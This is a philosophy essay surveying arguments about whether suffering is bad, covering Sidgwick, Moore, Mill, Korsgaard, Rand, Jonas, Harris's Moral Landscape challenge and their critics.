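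A claim can also seem certain only because it is a tautology. Sidgwick warned against such "sham-axioms". If "suffering" means "experience that it is bad to have", then suffering is certainly bad, but a sceptic can reply that there may be no suffering in that sense. To avoid this problem, the claim that suffering is bad has to use "suffering" in a purely descriptive sense, as "unpleasant" is used.

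The claim must also survive careful reflection, because people confuse intuitions with impulses and with opinions they have often heard. Sidgwick observed that many people see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although only custom decides what is polite. Custom is an unlikely source of the belief that burns are bad. Impulse is a more serious worry, because we tend to call whatever we desire desirable, and nearly everyone badly wants their own pain to stop. We can check for this by considering a pain we have no urge to stop, such as somebody's toothache in the twelfth century. Most people would still judge that it was bad. Sympathy may be influencing them, but aversion to their own pain is not enough to explain the judgement.

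Self-evident claims must be consistent with one another. If two clash, at least one needs a qualification, and Sidgwick doubted that the qualified version would always seem as evident as the original. Many people find it evident that the wicked deserve to suffer, which can seem to conflict with the claim that suffering is bad. Hookom notes that the intuitionist W. D. Ross made an exception for deserved pain. The philosopher Irwin Goldstein thought the exception unnecessary, because the just punishment is what is good in such cases, and pain would be a poor punishment if it were not bad. The careful version of the claim, that suffering is bad to some degree, is consistent with a punishment being good overall.

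Finally, competent judges must not disagree. Sidgwick reasoned that truth is the same for all minds, so if someone denies what I affirm, one of us is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, I should suspend judgment for now. Very few people deny that suffering is bad, but the ancient Stoics did, because they held that vice is the only evil, and moral nihilists do, because they deny that anything is bad. Sidgwick also found that almost everyone accepts the maxims of ordinary morality when they are vague, but not once they are made precise. The same is true of "suffering is bad" to a smaller extent, as Ross's exception shows. The claim comes closer to meeting this condition than most moral claims do, but it does not fully meet it.

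### Sidgwick's argument for "desirable consciousness"

Sidgwick looked for the ultimate good by elimination. He began by asking what about human life could be good in itself. Digestion and breathing, regarded purely as physical processes, are movements of particles, and he could not conceive that it mattered in itself how particles moved or for how long. He concluded that if life is good, its goodness must lie in consciousness.

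But some consciousness is painful, and to that extent undesirable. Sidgwick therefore rejected a view, popular among writers influenced by zoology, that an organism's well-being is its tendency to preserve itself or its species. If all life were as undesirable as its worst stretches, he replied, anything that tended to preserve it would be "unmitigatedly bad". People regard preserving life as good because they suppose the consciousness that comes with it is on the whole desirable. Sidgwick called the ultimate good "Desirable Consciousness".

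This might include more than pleasure, because people also think and make choices. Sidgwick judged that a thought is neither good nor bad when considered merely as a passing event in someone's mind, apart from the feelings that accompany it and whether it is true. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction. But if he later discovers that the supposed truth was false, he will think he chose wrongly, even though the discovery does not change what the experience was like. So he wanted a relation between his mind and the world, which is more than a state of consciousness.

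Sidgwick gave two reasons for denying that the mind's relations to truth, freedom or beauty are good in themselves. When he reflected calmly, he could justify the importance of these things only by the happiness they bring. He also thought that people's common-sense praise for them is roughly proportional to the happiness they produce. He admitted that this appeal to common sense could not be conclusive, since several cultivated people valued knowledge and art for their own sake.

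Each step of this argument relies on the reader's judgement that some candidate has no value of its own. Eliminating the others does not establish that the remaining candidate is good. A nihilist could agree that moving particles have no value and then say the same of pleasant feelings. The argument is more useful to someone who already believes that something about life is good and wants to know what it is. Sidgwick thought reasoning could give this kind of help with first principles.

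### Moore on proof and isolation

Moore agreed that nobody can derive the basic claims about what is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he called any attempt to argue for such a claim from other claims a sign of "confusion". In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explained that a self-evident claim is not true merely because it seems true to someone, or even to everyone. If it were, people's conviction would be evidence for the claim, and the claim would no longer be evident by itself.

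Moore distinguished the reason a claim is true from a person's reason for believing it. He thought "pleasure is the only good" was false, and that there was no further reason why. His reason for calling it false was his intuition that it was. He did not think intuition was infallible, so he needed a way to use it carefully.

Moore's method was the isolation test. *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of the same book, tells us to ask which things we would still judge good if they existed "by themselves, in absolute isolation". This guards against treating something as good in itself merely because we need it. Everyone needs oxygen, but a universe containing only oxygen would be worthless. The test also guards against assuming that if one part of a whole has no value alone, the other parts must hold all the whole's value. Moore believed that the value of a whole can be greater or less than the sum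 of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities.

To apply the test to pain, we can imagine a universe that contains one person's migraine and nothing else that matters. The migraine interrupts no work and warns of no illness. If it still seems bad, its effects are not the only reason it seems so. The test cannot persuade someone to whom the migraine seems neutral, because it only removes distractions from a judgement that each person still has to make.

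Moore used the test against Sidgwick's claim that nothing is good apart from consciousness. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. Sprigge suspects that Moore was imagining how the beautiful world would look to someone. If so, Moore failed to isolate it from consciousness. This difficulty is less serious for pain, since pain can't exist without someone feeling it.

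But the test may leave out something that matters. Swenson (2006), in *Pain and Value*, argues that two pains can involve the same sensation but differ in intrinsic value. A cook who cuts herself slicing a tomato might feel the same sensation as a patient at the first incision of a long operation without anaesthetic. According to Swenson, the patient's fear is part of her pain and makes it intrinsically much worse. Someone who imagined only the sensation would miss this. A defender of the test can reply that we should isolate the whole experience, including the fear.

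### The argument from the *Philebus*

Moore also used an argument from Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. Protarchus says that he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was pleased, remember that he had been, or expect to be pleased again. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no answer, and he also rejects a life of perfect wisdom without pleasure or pain. He thinks that everyone would prefer a mixture of wisdom and pleasure.

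Moore concluded that pleasure is distinct from consciousness of it. If a pleasure that nobody could ever be aware of would be worthless, then consciousness must be part of what is good, and so pleasure is not the only good. In *The Ideal* he likewise claimed that pain, however intense, would not be an evil if nobody were conscious of it.

Moore admitted that most hedonists had meant conscious pleasure, so they can easily accept this conclusion. The oyster example is also more complicated than Moore needed, because Socrates takes away knowledge, memory and expectation, and a creature could lack all of these and still feel pleasure. A cat enjoying the sun probably has no belief about whether it is enjoying itself. The argument makes it plausible that a pleasure is worthless if there is nothing it is like to have it, but does not establish that a creature must also know it is pleased for its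 pleasure to have value.

### Goldstein on why people prefer pleasure

A sceptic may suspect that people judge pain to be bad only because they happen to dislike it. Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, thought that people have a reason to seek pleasure and avoid pain. The other two explanations Goldstein considered were that this is a brute fact about how people are made, and that it is true by definition, because "pain" means an experience that the person does not want.

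Pain can't be defined simply as unwanted experience, because wanting to be rid of a sensation isn't enough to make it a pain. No desire could make the light brush of a finger against your cheek agonising, or make the feeling of a dentist's drill on a raw nerve intrinsically pleasant. People can also want pain. Goldstein quotes a scene from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Lise deliberately crushes her finger in a door and calls herself vile. In *Pain and masochism* (1983), he argued that the masochist's desire for pain is irrational, which implies that people can have such a desire.

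Goldstein argued against the idea of a brute fact by pointing out that people, dogs and gorillas have very different tastes but all normally avoid what is painful. He thought this would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing about pain warranted avoiding it. Pain also seems more fitting to dislike than pleasure. In *Why people prefer pleasure to pain* (1980), he proposed that pain gives us a reason to avoid it, and that intelligent beings, including many animals to some degree, tend to do what they have reason to do. On this view, the pain itself gave Hume's man a reason to hate it, even though he could not say why he did.

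Goldstein's case against the definition is strong, but his case against the brute fact is weaker. Animals could share an aversion to pain without sharing a reason for it, because those that did not mind injury would seldom have lived long. A lizard that jerks its foot off a hot stone presumably does not consider whether it has a reason. If people's aversion to pain has a similar cause, it is no coincidence that they share it. Pain may still seem to deserve our dislike, but the sceptic doubts that intuition.

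### Nagel on pain that belongs to someone else

Even if pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, other people may have no reason to care. Nagel (1986) argued in *The view from nowhere* that pain is bad impersonally, so everyone has some reason to want it to stop. He asked what happens when a person considers their own pain from an objective standpoint, seeing themselves as one person among many.

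Some desires lose their force from this standpoint. A man who wants a statue of himself in the town square can see why other people have no reason to want one, since his desire is essentially about himself. Nagel thought that aversion to pain is different, because someone in pain objects to the experience and can do so without thinking of it as theirs. Someone judging objectively can therefore adopt the sufferer's attitude: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

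Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that this conclusion does not follow. Everyone's pain may be equally awful for the person who has it, but that would give other people a reason to stop it only if the awfulness were bad from everyone's point of view, which Nagel had not shown. The absence of the thought "this is mine" from the experience also proves little. A hungry baby probably has no thought of itself either, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants everyone to have milk.

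Hookom thinks Nagel's argument relies on an implausible description of what being in pain is like. He prefers a view he associates with Kant, that pain is bad because people do not like being in it.

Nagel's conclusion is more convincing than his argument for it. Someone who finds a stranger with a broken leg will usually think that the stranger's pain is itself a reason to help, and it would be odd to insist that only the stranger has a reason to want it to stop. But this judgement is another intuition, and a sceptic who does not share it will not acquire it from how his own headaches feel.

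### The objection from grief

Grief is painful, but many people would not want to be without it. The philosopher Troy Jollimore, whose argument Hookom discusses, imagines a woman called Melissa who cannot grieve. When her friend Bob dies, she says she will miss him but will soon make new friends who can give her everything he did. Jollimore thinks Melissa doesn't understand what it is to lose a friend.

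He thinks the pain of grief is part of that understanding. Judging a belief by how it makes us feel would be wishful thinking, and he thinks we should not judge grief that way either. Grief is appropriate when it matches a real loss. If he is right, the unpleasantness of grief gives the mourner no reason to avoid it, and not every unpleasant experience is bad in itself.

Nagel's own claim may still hold because, as Hookom notes, he restricted it to physical pain. But the restricted claim leaves out some of the worst suffering, which is not physical. A defender of the broader claim can say that the hurt in grief is bad, although the grief as a whole is fitting and perhaps good. Goldstein similarly thought that malice could be a bad state containing a good pleasure. Hookom replies that every actual pain is pain together with whatever makes it grief, a burn or a toothache. If only the painful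 aspect is bad, it no longer follows that any particular experience of pain is bad in itself.

The way people treat mourners suggests that the pain of grief still matters. Friends try to comfort a widow without wishing that she were like Melissa. If two widows understood their losses equally well, most people would think it worse to be the one who hurt more. Jollimore could answer that the one who hurt less must have understood less, but this is hard to believe of every small difference in pain. Grief gives us good reason to doubt that we should always wish suffering away, but it is weaker evidence that suffering is sometimes not bad in any respect.

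### Whether "self-evident" only names a strong conviction

Audi distinguishes self-evident beliefs from beliefs that people hold firmly but cannot defend, though a critic may suspect that "self-evident" is just a name for the latter. On his account, the justification for a self-evident belief comes from understanding it. A football supporter may be convinced that his team will win, but nobody could learn this just by understanding the sentence.

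Insight and prejudice can feel the same, so they are harder to tell apart in practice. Sidgwick's four conditions help because even a firmly held belief can fail them, so "self-evident" means more than "strongly believed". But a widely shared prejudice could still meet all four.

Sinhababu's argument from moral disagreement is a more direct threat. Intuitionists can answer that a person may fail to understand a self-evident claim, or may understand it but reject it because of some theory. A nihilist, for example, may deny that suffering is bad because she thinks science leaves no room for value. The disagreement may also be about a different claim. Sidgwick and Moore, after careful reflection, disagreed about whether pleasure is the only good but agreed that felt pain is bad. This is a reason to trust intuition less about what the only goods are than about whether pain is bad.

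These replies work only if the intuitionist can identify the dissenter's mistake without pointing to the dissent itself. If the intuitionist can find nothing that the Stoics misunderstood, apart from their refusal to call pain an evil, then by Sidgwick's own rule the intuitionist should be less confident. Agreement that pain is bad is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people who all hate being in pain might agree that it was bad even if it were not.

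Intuitionists also compare ethics with logic. Nobody can prove that a statement and its denial are never both true without relying on that principle. A sceptic who rejects every unproved claim must therefore give up logic, and with it the argument for scepticism. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to moral axioms only because they have no proof. But it is hard to reject the principles of logic and still say anything definite, whereas a nihilist can describe the world, make plans and argue consistently without ever agreeing that suffering is bad. People who find it evident that suffering is bad can therefore believe it without proof, but the comparison with logic gives the nihilist no reason to agree.

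## Arguments from desire and the striving of living things

Philosophers in the third camp try to infer what is worth wanting from what living things want or pursue. They start from facts that hardly anyone disputes. People act for reasons and want to be happy, and even a nihilist who plans a holiday wants to enjoy it. Very simple organisms also keep themselves alive. Each argument has a step where a fact is supposed to support a judgement of value, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

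### Mill's proof

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He admitted that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way. But he thought there was a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that could lead a thinking person to accept or reject a claim, and he offered a proof of this kind in the fourth chapter.

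Mill compared "desirable" with "visible" and "audible". The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he thought, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since everyone desires their own happiness, he concluded that happiness is a good.

Mill then argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons".

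Mill still had to show that only happiness is good, which required him to argue that people desire nothing else for its own sake. He conceded that people also desire things we ordinarily distinguish from happiness. Some people love virtue, and misers love money, although money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Mill explained that people first want money for the pleasures it buys, come to associate it with them, and end up wanting it for itself. By then, having money has become part of their happiness. He believed careful self-observation would show that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon".

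### Moore's charge of fallacy

Mill moves from fact to value when he infers that happiness is desirable because people desire it. In the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore called the fallacy in this step obvious. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means deserving to be desired, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. Seeing a ship therefore proves that it is visible, but wanting a cigarette doesn't prove that one ought to want it. Moore pointed out that people can have bad desires, which would be impossible if desiring a thing were enough to make it good.

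Moore thought Mill had in effect defined "good" as "desired". On that definition, the claim that we ought to desire happiness because we do desire it would mean only that we desire it because we desire it.

Moore also denied that people desire only pleasure. When he wanted a glass of port, the thought of drinking it might please him, and this pleasure might help cause his desire. But he wanted the port as well as any pleasure he expected from it. If he had wanted only the pleasure, his desire would not have directed him to port rather than to wormwood, a bitter herb. Moore also thought it absurd to call the miser's coins part of a feeling. Mill could answer that the miser's pleasure in owning the coins, rather than the coins themselves, is part of his happiness, but the miser wants the coins too.

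The port and the coins are problems for Mill's claim that happiness is the only good, but they leave open whether it is one good among others. The step to the general happiness has a separate problem, since the aggregate of all persons is not a person and has no desires. And Mill had argued only that each person's happiness is good to that person, which gives nobody else a reason to promote it. If he had shown that each person's happiness is good without qualification, it would be natural to conclude that everyone's happiness together is good too. Carlson found a similar gap in Nagel's argument about pain.

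### Desire as evidence of value

Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, reads Mill more charitably, as offering desire as evidence of value rather than a definition of it. Mill thought that all knowledge rests on experience, so he could not say, as Sidgwick did, that reason grasps first principles directly. He had to find support for them in the senses or in "internal consciousness", people's awareness of their own feelings. Mill counted desire among these feelings, so he looked to desire for evidence of what is desirable.

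On this reading, the evidence has to pass a test. Feldblyum follows the Mill scholar John Skorupski in calling it "thinking from within". A person examines one of their judgements and asks whether they would still accept it if they knew where it came from. Someone who thinks Justin Bieber is a mediocre singer, for example, may realise that he thinks so only because he is jealous. Bieber may still be mediocre, but the critic has lost his reason for believing it. In a shortened form, Feldblyum's version of the argument runs:

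1. Only an appeal to experience can show that something is good in itself.
2. What is good in itself is what is desirable for its own sake, and the relevant experience is desire.
3. If a judgement that something is desirable survives thinking from within, this is proof of it, though proof that could turn out to be mistaken.
4. Anyone who thinks from within about their desire for pleasure will acknowledge that pleasure is desirable for its own sake.
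5. Therefore pleasure is good in itself.

This version escapes Moore's charge because it does not define "good" as "desired" and it allows for bad desires. Some desires will fail the test.

The argument now moves from fact to value in its fourth premise. A person who reflects on her desire for pleasure may notice only that she still has it, in which case she has learned something about herself but nothing yet about value. Or she may judge that pleasure deserves to be desired. That judgement supports the conclusion, but it looks much like one of Sidgwick's intuitions, although Mill denied that there were any. Someone who suspects that people would value pleasure whether or not it was good will also doubt that the judgement has passed the test.

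Desire is still some evidence of what is good. Mill remarked that if people did not treat happiness as an end in practice, nothing could ever convince them that it was one. A theory whose ultimate good was something nobody had ever wanted would be very hard to believe. Hedonism avoids this problem because people do want pleasure.

### Korsgaard on acting for reasons

Korsgaard, who disagreed with Rawlette about what makes pain painful, begins by asking what people must already accept about themselves when they act for a reason.

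In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) develops an idea of Immanuel Kant's. A cat that sees something small scurrying simply takes it as a thing to chase. Human beings, she argues, are also aware of their inclinations, so they can ask whether they should act on them. Suppose a woman feels like learning the cello. Once she asks herself whether to do it, the inclination no longer settles the matter. If she decides to go ahead, she is treating the cello as worth learning.

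Korsgaard thinks that people create values rather than find them, and that whatever is good must be good for someone. On this view, if a woman chooses to learn the cello, it is worth learning because it matters to her. In choosing it, she therefore treats herself as someone whose ends are worth pursuing, or, in Kant's phrase, as an end in itself.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, which summarises her 2018 book, divides this view of oneself into an active and a passive part. The active part is the thought that my choices can make laws for myself and others, which only a rational being can have. The passive part is the thought that my good is absolutely valuable. Korsgaard thinks the only ground for this second thought is that things can be good or bad for me. Things can also be good or bad for a dog, so if that is reason enough to treat my good as absolutely valuable, I have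 to treat the dog's good the same way. As Sebo (2019) puts it in a review, anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends.

Pleasure and pain have a smaller role here than for Mill. Korsgaard says that an animal's good is to function well, which she considers essentially the same as its life. Pleasure helps a healthy animal perceive what is good for it, and feeling pleasure on the right occasions is part of functioning well. Presumably pain matters as a perception of what is bad for the animal. The argument would then give us a reason to care about a scalded dog because the dog's good matters, not because pain is bad in itself.

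Korsgaard moves from fact to value when she goes from what people must think about themselves to what is valuable. But people may not have to think this about themselves. The cellist might believe that learning the cello is worthwhile for her without believing that anyone else has a reason to care. And even an unavoidable belief may be false. Korsgaard can reply that if people create values, there is no independent fact about value that could make their belief false. But then her argument would show only that nobody who acts for reasons can consistently deny the value of the dog's good, not that it was valuable before anyone reasoned about it.

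### Enoch's question and the answers to it

Philosophers who try to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent are called constitutivists. David Enoch objected in 2006 that their arguments cannot give anyone a reason to be an agent. The rules of chess determine how a bishop may move, but they bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and they don't provide that reason. Enoch thought that the norms of agency, likewise, bind only those who have a reason to be agents. He imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is essential to being one. If a philosopher tells her that nobody can act without that aim, she can reply that she is happy to do something very similar to acting, and ask why she should be an agent instead.

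Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that anyone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. This is true even of someone deciding whether to commit suicide. Chess is different, because a player can stop playing and then consider whether the game is worth playing. If the shmagent argues with the philosopher, she is already an agent, and if she does not argue, she has made no objection. Ferrero allows that people stop being agents when they fall asleep or die, and that agents who examine agency may fail to find a justification for it.

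Others question whether constitutivists need to answer Enoch at all. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen, 2018) argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority.

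Ferrero's reply makes it hard to see how anyone could challenge agency from outside it. But being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to value it. A man who could not stop playing chess might be unable to avoid trying to win, but that would not make winning more worthwhile.

Even if Ferrero is right that agency is inescapable, Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that suffering matters. Ferrero describes agency as the ability to respond to reasons, to ask for them and to give them. A person could do all of this while believing that promises give people reasons but feelings never do. To rule out this view, Korsgaard also has to show that acting for reasons commits people to the absolute value of their own good.

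### Rand on life as the ultimate value

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand tried to derive value from life itself. Moen reconstructs her argument, which she gave mainly in "The Objectivist Ethics". She defined a value as something that one acts to gain or keep. A cat trying to catch a mouse and a mouse trying to escape each pursue a value, while stones and windows pursue nothing. Living things also have to act to keep existing, while lifeless matter, Rand thought, can change its form but never ceases to exist. She asked her readers to imagine a robot that moves about but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. In her view it could have no values, because it would have nothing to lose. She concluded that only life makes values possible, and that life is the ultimate value.

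Moen agrees that values exist only in relation to living agents but denies that this makes life the thing most worth valuing. A concert depends on a hall, but people rarely go for the sake of the hall. Rand also knew that people often act against their own survival, and she wanted to say that they should not.

Rand moved from fact to value through a choice to live. Someone who makes this choice has reason to do whatever living requires, and if someone does not make it, she wrote, "nature will take its course". This seems to make morality optional. A suicide terrorist has apparently not chosen to live, but few people would accept that he therefore has no obligations.

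Rand's defenders have tried to solve this problem, and Moen thinks that none of the four he discusses succeeds:

- Douglas Rasmussen says that life is valuable because of what it is, whatever anyone chooses. Moen answers that the biology of self-preservation does not tell people what they ought to do.
- Nathaniel Branden says that people who act without taking life as their standard contradict themselves, since they must be alive to act. Moen answers that this commits them to valuing life to some extent, but not above everything else. A hedonist values life too, because the dead enjoy nothing.
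- Irfan Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle that a statement and its denial are never both true, which people rely on even when they argue against it. Moen answers that a person can pursue some other ultimate value without relying on the idea that life is the ultimate one.
- Allan Gotthelf says that the choice is not optional, because there is no standard by which to judge it until someone has made it. Moen answers that people plainly do have other options. Kantians and utilitarians choose different ultimate values and stay alive.

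Moen also uses examples to argue that value depends on feeling, not on the risk of death. Survival would not matter to a destructible robot that felt nothing, but an indestructible robot with human emotions would have a reason not to burn down its own house. A patient can spend $5 on an anaesthetic that will prevent agony during an operation but won't affect its result. A prisoner can choose between a lethal injection that takes ten minutes and a crucifixion that takes two days. If life were the ultimate value, the patient would have no reason to buy the anaesthetic and the prisoner should choose crucifixion.

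The operation is also awkward for Korsgaard. A patient who feels pain when a surgeon cuts her is functioning as a healthy animal should, so it is not obvious how the anaesthetic would help her function well. Korsgaard might reply that agony disrupts the rest of the patient's functioning. But most people would think the pain was bad for the patient even if it disrupted nothing important.

Moen concludes that happiness is what is ultimately worth having. People do not choose this value, Moen adds, in the way Rand's followers choose life. They acknowledge that happiness is better than suffering, and Moen finds it impossible not to. But Moen admits that no argument could convince someone who truly did not see this. Although the argument starts from cats chasing mice, it ends up relying on what people find in their own experience.

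### Jonas on purpose and being

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) wanted to establish that humanity must not risk its own extinction. To do this, he tried to show that it is better for living things to exist than for there to be none. He made the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, building on his earlier book about biology, *The Phenomenon of Life*.

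Jonas's first claim is that living things have purposes. A stone lasts by remaining the same piece of matter, but an organism constantly replaces the matter it is made of, and dies if it stops. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, explain that for Jonas an organism's existence is therefore a task it must keep performing, and that it needs things from its surroundings to do so.

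Jonas also argued from evolution. People know from their own experience that they have purposes, and they descend by small steps from much simpler creatures, so he thought it unlikely that purpose first appeared with human beings. He found purpose even in the way the simplest organisms respond to a stimulus. Korsgaard is more cautious, and says only that living things carry on "as if they had a purpose".

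Jonas next claims that having purposes is good. When an animal looks for water, that makes only the water good, and only for that animal, whereas Jonas wanted to show that it is good that there are creatures that look for things at all. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes the passage where he calls the mere capacity to have purposes "a good-in-itself". Jonas says we grasp with "intuitive certainty" that this capacity is infinitely superior to purposelessness. He calls this the "ontological axiom", meaning a starting point about the nature of being.

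Jonas then argues that being is better than non-being. If it is better for there to be purposes than not, a universe with living things is better than a lifeless one, and so also better than nothing. He thinks living things show this too, because every organism that struggles against death affirms its existence. In his view, only humans can take responsibility for other living things, so their first duty is to ensure that humans continue to exist.

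Jonas knew the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". He replied that the objection assumes that what "is" contains no value, an idea philosophers have borrowed from the natural sciences. He was right that people who define facts as value-free will find no value among them, but this does not show that facts contain value.

Jonas's argument moves from fact to value in the axiom itself. A purpose makes some outcomes count as success and others as failure, but it does not follow that having the purpose is good. An animal might spend its whole life trying to escape from a trap and never succeed. It has the capacity for purposes, but it is hard to believe that its existence is infinitely better than a stone's. Jonas could say that the capacity is good and the frustration bad, but then he would have to show that the good outweighs the bad.

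The philosopher Paul Ricœur raised a different doubt. According to Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, he thought biology could show only that life is interested in continuing, and that human dignity and responsibility need another foundation. They answer that, for Jonas, organisms not only preserve themselves but also change and open up new possibilities. This makes Jonas's biology richer, but they do not try to settle whether it is enough to support an ethics.

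### What remains after Jonas's endnote

Jonas came close to conceding that he had not proved his axiom. In the main text he said that treating it as an axiom may be a matter of "ultimate metaphysical choice". In an endnote, which Dinneen also quotes, he described the argument as somewhat *ad hominem*, because it "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". He meant that the argument relies on something his readers already prefer, not that it attacks anyone personally. He added that this bias might restore the balance, because philosophy had long neglected the matter.

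Dinneen takes the endnote as a sign that Jonas wrote to persuade the public at a time of ecological danger rather than out of philosophical certainty. But Dinneen doubts that Jonas merely meant to flatter his readers' prejudices, since Jonas's ethics seems designed to challenge them.

Jonas's talk of a preference and a choice undermines the claim that the axiom is self-evident. If people know with intuitive certainty that purpose is better than purposelessness, they have no need to choose it. If they do choose it, someone who prefers a lifeless universe has not made a mistake. The other part of his concession, that denying the axiom is logically possible, is compatible with self-evidence, because intuitionists do not claim that only tautologies are self-evident.

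The argument can still work on people who share the preference. If a woman is glad that there are living creatures but does not care whether they all die out, Jonas can reasonably expect her to explain why, though she may be able to. This could be enough for a book meant to stop people from gambling with the future of humanity, since most of its readers probably share the preference. Jonas can also point out that his opponents make an assumption when they take nature to be value-free. Both sides would then be relying on assumptions, but a neutral reader would still have no reason to prefer his.

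Jonas's argument can't show that every living thing already affirms existence. VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy* quotes his memoirs, where he says that affirmation is implicit in "any sentient and conscious existence". He said that his own relationship to existence had always been affirming, even in misfortune. But he also recalled that his mother found life painful because of all the suffering and poverty in the world. Her body kept itself alive in the same way as his, and she had purposes, but she could not tell from this whether life was good.

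## The view that its value is a starting assumption, as in science or mathematics

Philosophers in the fourth camp treat "suffering is bad" as a postulate and judge it by what people can build on it. Jonas called his own starting point an axiom, but he worried that his readers might merely prefer it. These philosophers would say that the lack of a proof, at least, is no reason to worry.

Scientists rely on claims they can't prove. Warren's examples in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone* are that past regularities will continue and that truth is worth pursuing. No experiment could establish the first, because using past experiments to predict the future already assumes it. Physicists rely on it anyway, and this isn't considered a flaw in physics. If "suffering is bad" has the same standing, its lack of a proof is no objection to it.

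### Harris and the worst possible misery

The neuroscientist Sam Harris argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can, in principle, answer moral questions. He reasoned that values depend on minds that can flourish or suffer, and that minds are part of the natural world that scientists study. The philosopher Russell Blackford objected in a review that no scientist had discovered the value of well-being, and that the "ought" Harris derived was one he had already put into the foundations of his system.

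Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, agreed that he had presupposed a value but denied that this was a fault. He argued that science also presupposes values, such as respect for evidence and logical coherence. A person who doesn't share these values cannot do science, and cannot attack them in a way that anyone else should find compelling.

Harris thinks one moral claim can be assumed in the same way. He describes a situation in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can, which he calls "the worst possible misery for everyone". He sees no problem in presupposing that this is bad and worth avoiding, and he says that someone who denies that it is bad "simply isn't making sense".

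He also compares morality with medicine. Nobody can show scientifically that people should value health, and health is hard to define. An orthopaedist who treats basketball players and one who treats yoga teachers may disagree about what a healthy body can do. But medicine is still a science, and doctors do not have to answer someone who sees nothing unhealthy about smallpox.

Nagel supported Harris on this point in a review that Harris quotes. He wrote that a world where everyone was maximally miserable would be worse than one where everyone was happy, and that this is as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice, though not true by definition. He thought people doubt such claims because they assume that only something like a physical fact could make a value judgement true. Nagel's view is closer to intuitionism than to Harris's position, since Nagel thinks we can see that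 the claim is true, whereas Harris's comparison with science requires only that we cannot do without it.

### The essay contest of 2014

In August 2013, Harris invited anyone who disagreed with his book to refute its central argument in under 1,000 words. The best essay would win $2,000, or $20,000 if it changed his mind. Blackford judged the more than 400 entries. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014) contains his report and the winning essay by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University.

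Born argued that the axioms of science and Harris's moral axioms serve different purposes. Respect for logic and evidence motivates an inquiry and gives it a framework. It leads scientists to prefer theories that are consistent and well supported, but it doesn't determine which theories those will be. Harris's axioms are that well-being is the only thing with intrinsic value and that people ought to maximise it. Harris therefore assumes at the start the most basic answers a science of morality could find.

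Born also thought the comparison with medicine failed. Medicine has to assume that health is good, because it is hard to imagine medicine without that aim. But people can imagine a study of morality that doesn't assume well-being is the highest good, since serious rival theories exist. Born reasoned that if there are moral truths to discover, a science of morality should work out which theory is correct, as physicists do for the physical world.

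Blackford reported that many entrants had made this objection and that Born had made it most persuasively. He added that science arguably must presuppose certain standards of evidence and logic but need not presuppose the value of well-being. People can defend that value only by philosophical reasoning or appealing to intuition.

In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) replied that Born was holding ethics to a standard that no science can meet. Physicists, for example, cannot use physics to justify the logic they reason with. Harris also argued that the axioms of science do more than provide a framework, because they determine what scientists find reasonable, or even intelligible, at every stage.

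He also did not accept that his axioms settle the findings in advance. He pictures all possible experiences as a landscape where height stands for well-being. Its countless peaks represent different ways of flourishing, and he expects many of them to be "stranger than I can imagine". He describes ethics as the problem of navigating this landscape.

### Whether the analogy holds

Harris is right that the rules of evidence affect what scientists conclude. A researcher who insists on repeatable observations, for example, will reject most reports of miracles. But the rules usually leave the answer open. Two astronomers who accept the same rules can disagree about whether a distant planet has water and then find out. Nobody in Harris's science of morality could find out whether misery is bad, because everyone in it has already agreed that it is.

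The many peaks do not change this. Researchers might discover that life in a monastery and life in a large, noisy family produce equal well-being. This would be a surprising fact about what causes well-being, but Harris had already decided that well-being is what makes a peak high, so Born has the stronger argument on this point.

The rules of evidence have also passed a test they could have failed. Their success is not an independent proof, since we know about it only by observation. But if predictions based on past experience usually went wrong, people who trusted evidence would have evidence against trusting it. It is hard to think of anything that would count in the same way against assuming that misery is bad.

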